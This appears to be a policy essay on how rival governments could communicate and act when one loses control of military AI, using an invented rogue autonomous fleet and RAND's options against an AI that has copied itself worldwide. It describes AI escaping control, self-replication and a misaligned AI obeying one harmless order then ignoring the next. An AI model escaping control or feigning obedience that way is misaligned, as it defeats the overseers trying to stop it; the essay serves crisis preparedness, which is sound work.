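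On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. On their screens the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose officers activated the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes they could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was, but it happened even though Norway had taken the proper precaution of giving notice.

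The 1963 memorandum requires messages to be delivered to the head of government. But in 1995 the radar crews most needed the notice, and in the case of the lost fleet it would be the captains of the exercising ships and whoever sets the rules for those ships' automatic defences. If a warning must pass through five offices, each with a 90% chance of relaying it in time, it has a 59% chance of arriving in time. A second, independent and equally reliable route raises this to 83%. If regular drills make each office 99% reliable, a single route has a 95% chance of delivering the warning in time, so practice may help more than another telephone line.

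AI also leaves states less time to get a message through. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the great powers avoided war during the Cold War partly because they communicated directly and their decisions took hours. The state that lost control of its fleet has five hours in total, and would have far less if the ships were aircraft.

### The channel agreed in 2026

The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 could carry a warning that one state has lost control of its military AI. The two governments' descriptions of the channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical and do not define an incident. Scott Bessent described it on 10 November as a channel for rapid warnings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China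 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving each side's models, which suggests more concern with AI companies' products than with warships. Citing a Chinese statement that gave few details, Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An incident with an autonomous fleet would be both an AI matter and a military one, so unless the governments decide in advance which line to use, officials on each line could assume that the other is handling it.

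A communication line that nobody has used before is also a poor way to explain that 40 warships have stopped obeying orders. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore calls for regular talks before the first emergency.

### What should trigger a warning

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend. This definition would exclude a fleet that the enemy has jammed but that is still carrying out its last orders correctly, even though the owner can't recall the ships and the rival would want to know that. The definition also requires the owner to judge whether the AI is doing something unintended, which may take days of investigation.

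*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) instead sorts incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which helps in choosing a response. If the owner can still stop its ships by sinking them, regaining control is costly but possible. If the AI has copied itself across the world's computers, control may be impossible to regain. Gruetzemacher recommends immediate investment in limiting what such an AI could attack.

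Duty officers would do better with a trigger that anyone can observe, because they can't use either distinction to decide when to warn other states. For example, they could call when an armed system has not acknowledged a stop order for 30 minutes and is within a day's travel of foreign forces. This would produce some false alarms, since radios fail. But frequent warnings about minor incidents would keep the channel in use and make each warning less of an admission of failure.

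Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing US–China talks about maritime incidents. The forum could agree on what would trigger a joint response and adapt the 1972 rules to autonomous systems. For instance, a ban on simulated attacks is more important when the targeted ship might not recognise a bluff. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also think confidence-building measures like these are more realistic for now than limits on military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

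### What to reveal, and whether the rival will exploit it

In the invented case, the owner decides to call the rival. To keep its own ships safe, the rival needs to know how many vessels are involved, where they are, how far their weapons reach, what their last orders were and what they are likely to treat as a threat. It does not need the software or the codes. The owner should be most careful about revealing the cause. If it suspects that a certain radar signal set the fleet off, it could tell the rival to avoid that signal and several harmless ones. This could protect the rival's ships without revealing the weakness.

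The call gives the rival a strong reason for restraint. A government that sees 40 warships approaching may want to hit the enemy's headquarters before the ships fire. But if the ships no longer take orders from headquarters, destroying it would not stop them and would remove the people best able to help.

However, the call also reveals weakness. Deterrence requires (r − q)L ≥ B. Suppose the rival would gain B = 40 by seizing the islands and lose L = 100 if the owner's forces struck back, which it had thought 90% likely (r). The danger from the lost fleet is the same whether or not the rival attacks, so it cancels out. If the rival now thinks there is a 50% chance that the rest of the owner's force has the same fault, r drops to 45%, and deterrence barely holds. If it thinks the chance is 60%, r drops to 36%, and deterrence fails. An owner therefore risks less by being honest if its other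 ships have human crews or run different software.

The owner can share information in stages. It could first send the fleet's position and say that nobody ordered the movement, then ask the rival to end its exercise and move its ships out of range. If the rival does so, the owner can share more. The rival will wonder whether the story is cover for an attack, and may ask the owner to keep its remaining forces in port.

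### Who may attack the fleet

The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents makes the owner of a stray nuclear weapon responsible for stopping it, and the same rule makes sense for military AI that its state no longer controls. If the owner sinks its own AI-controlled ships, nobody can mistake this for an attack by the rival. But the rival's navy is closer to those ships and will not wait for them to attack first.

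If the rival fires first, the owner's other automated forces might treat this as the start of a war. The owner could prevent this by giving the rival permission in advance to sink any of the 40 listed ships inside a stated area until a stated hour, and by keeping its other forces outside that area. Such permission is easier to give for uncrewed ships because no sailors would die. The owner might worry more that the rival could recover secret equipment from the wrecks, and could ask that both sides leave them alone or raise them together.

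Attacking may also be more dangerous than waiting if the ships will run out of fuel in four days and both navies can clear the area. A system that still defends itself could respond to the first missile by firing all its weapons. Only the owner's engineers are likely to know whether it would, so the rival has a reason to consult them before attacking.

### If the AI is no longer only on the ships

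The problem is far worse if the AI has copied itself to computers around the world. Vermeer examined three responses to an AI that has spread globally and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, choosing options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and quickly:

| Option | Purpose | Harm it would do | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Damage electronics and power supplies with an electromagnetic pulse | Blackouts and lost communications over huge areas; possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield equipment, and reaching 10% of the world's land might take about 150 explosions |
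| Shutting down the internet | Stop the AI spreading and its copies coordinating | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, infrastructure and armed forces | The network has many spare routes, and existing copies would survive |
| Specialised AI tools | Take over the computing power the AI needs, or delete it | The tools might themselves escape control | The idea is speculative and might fail against a sophisticated AI |

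Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such an escape is therefore the top priority. Cutting the power to a few data centres would do much less harm, but Vermeer sets such local measures aside because they would not reach an AI that had spread worldwide. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to protect models' weights, which should also make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers.

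Even the options meant for one country acting alone depend on its rivals. Vermeer writes that explosions in space would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike unless other nuclear powers had been told beforehand and believed what they were told. If the internet were shut down, governments would have to hunt down the remaining copies of the AI without it, so any crisis line should run on separate equipment, as the cable and radio links of 1963 did. In the RAND exercise on attribution, players who suspected a rogue AI immediately wanted China's help, and they would have needed a working line to ask for it.

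### How both sides learn that it is over

Suppose the two navies sink 31 of the ships, seven run out of fuel, and two are missing. The owner thinks the missing ships sank, but the rival can't rule out that they are drifting with their engines off or that the owner has quietly recovered them. Both governments keep their forces on alert, which makes a further accident more likely. If both sides checked off an agreed list of hull numbers against photographs or wreckage, they would at least narrow the dispute to two ships.

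The crisis is harder to end if the owner says it has regained control. The rival could ask the owner to turn the ships to a course and at a time that the rival chooses. Turning would show that somebody can steer them, but a misaligned AI might obey a harmless order and ignore the next one. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument can show that an AI is safe.

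The rival would therefore do better to ask for steps it can observe. The owner could tow the seven drifting ships into port and remove their missiles while the rival's officers watch. The rival may also want the owner to keep every other ship running the same model in port until the cause is found, but the owner may think this too dangerous. They could instead agree to let a limited number of ships return to sea each week, each with a crew aboard who can cut the power to its weapons. The rival could then watch for another failure while the owner restores its defences.
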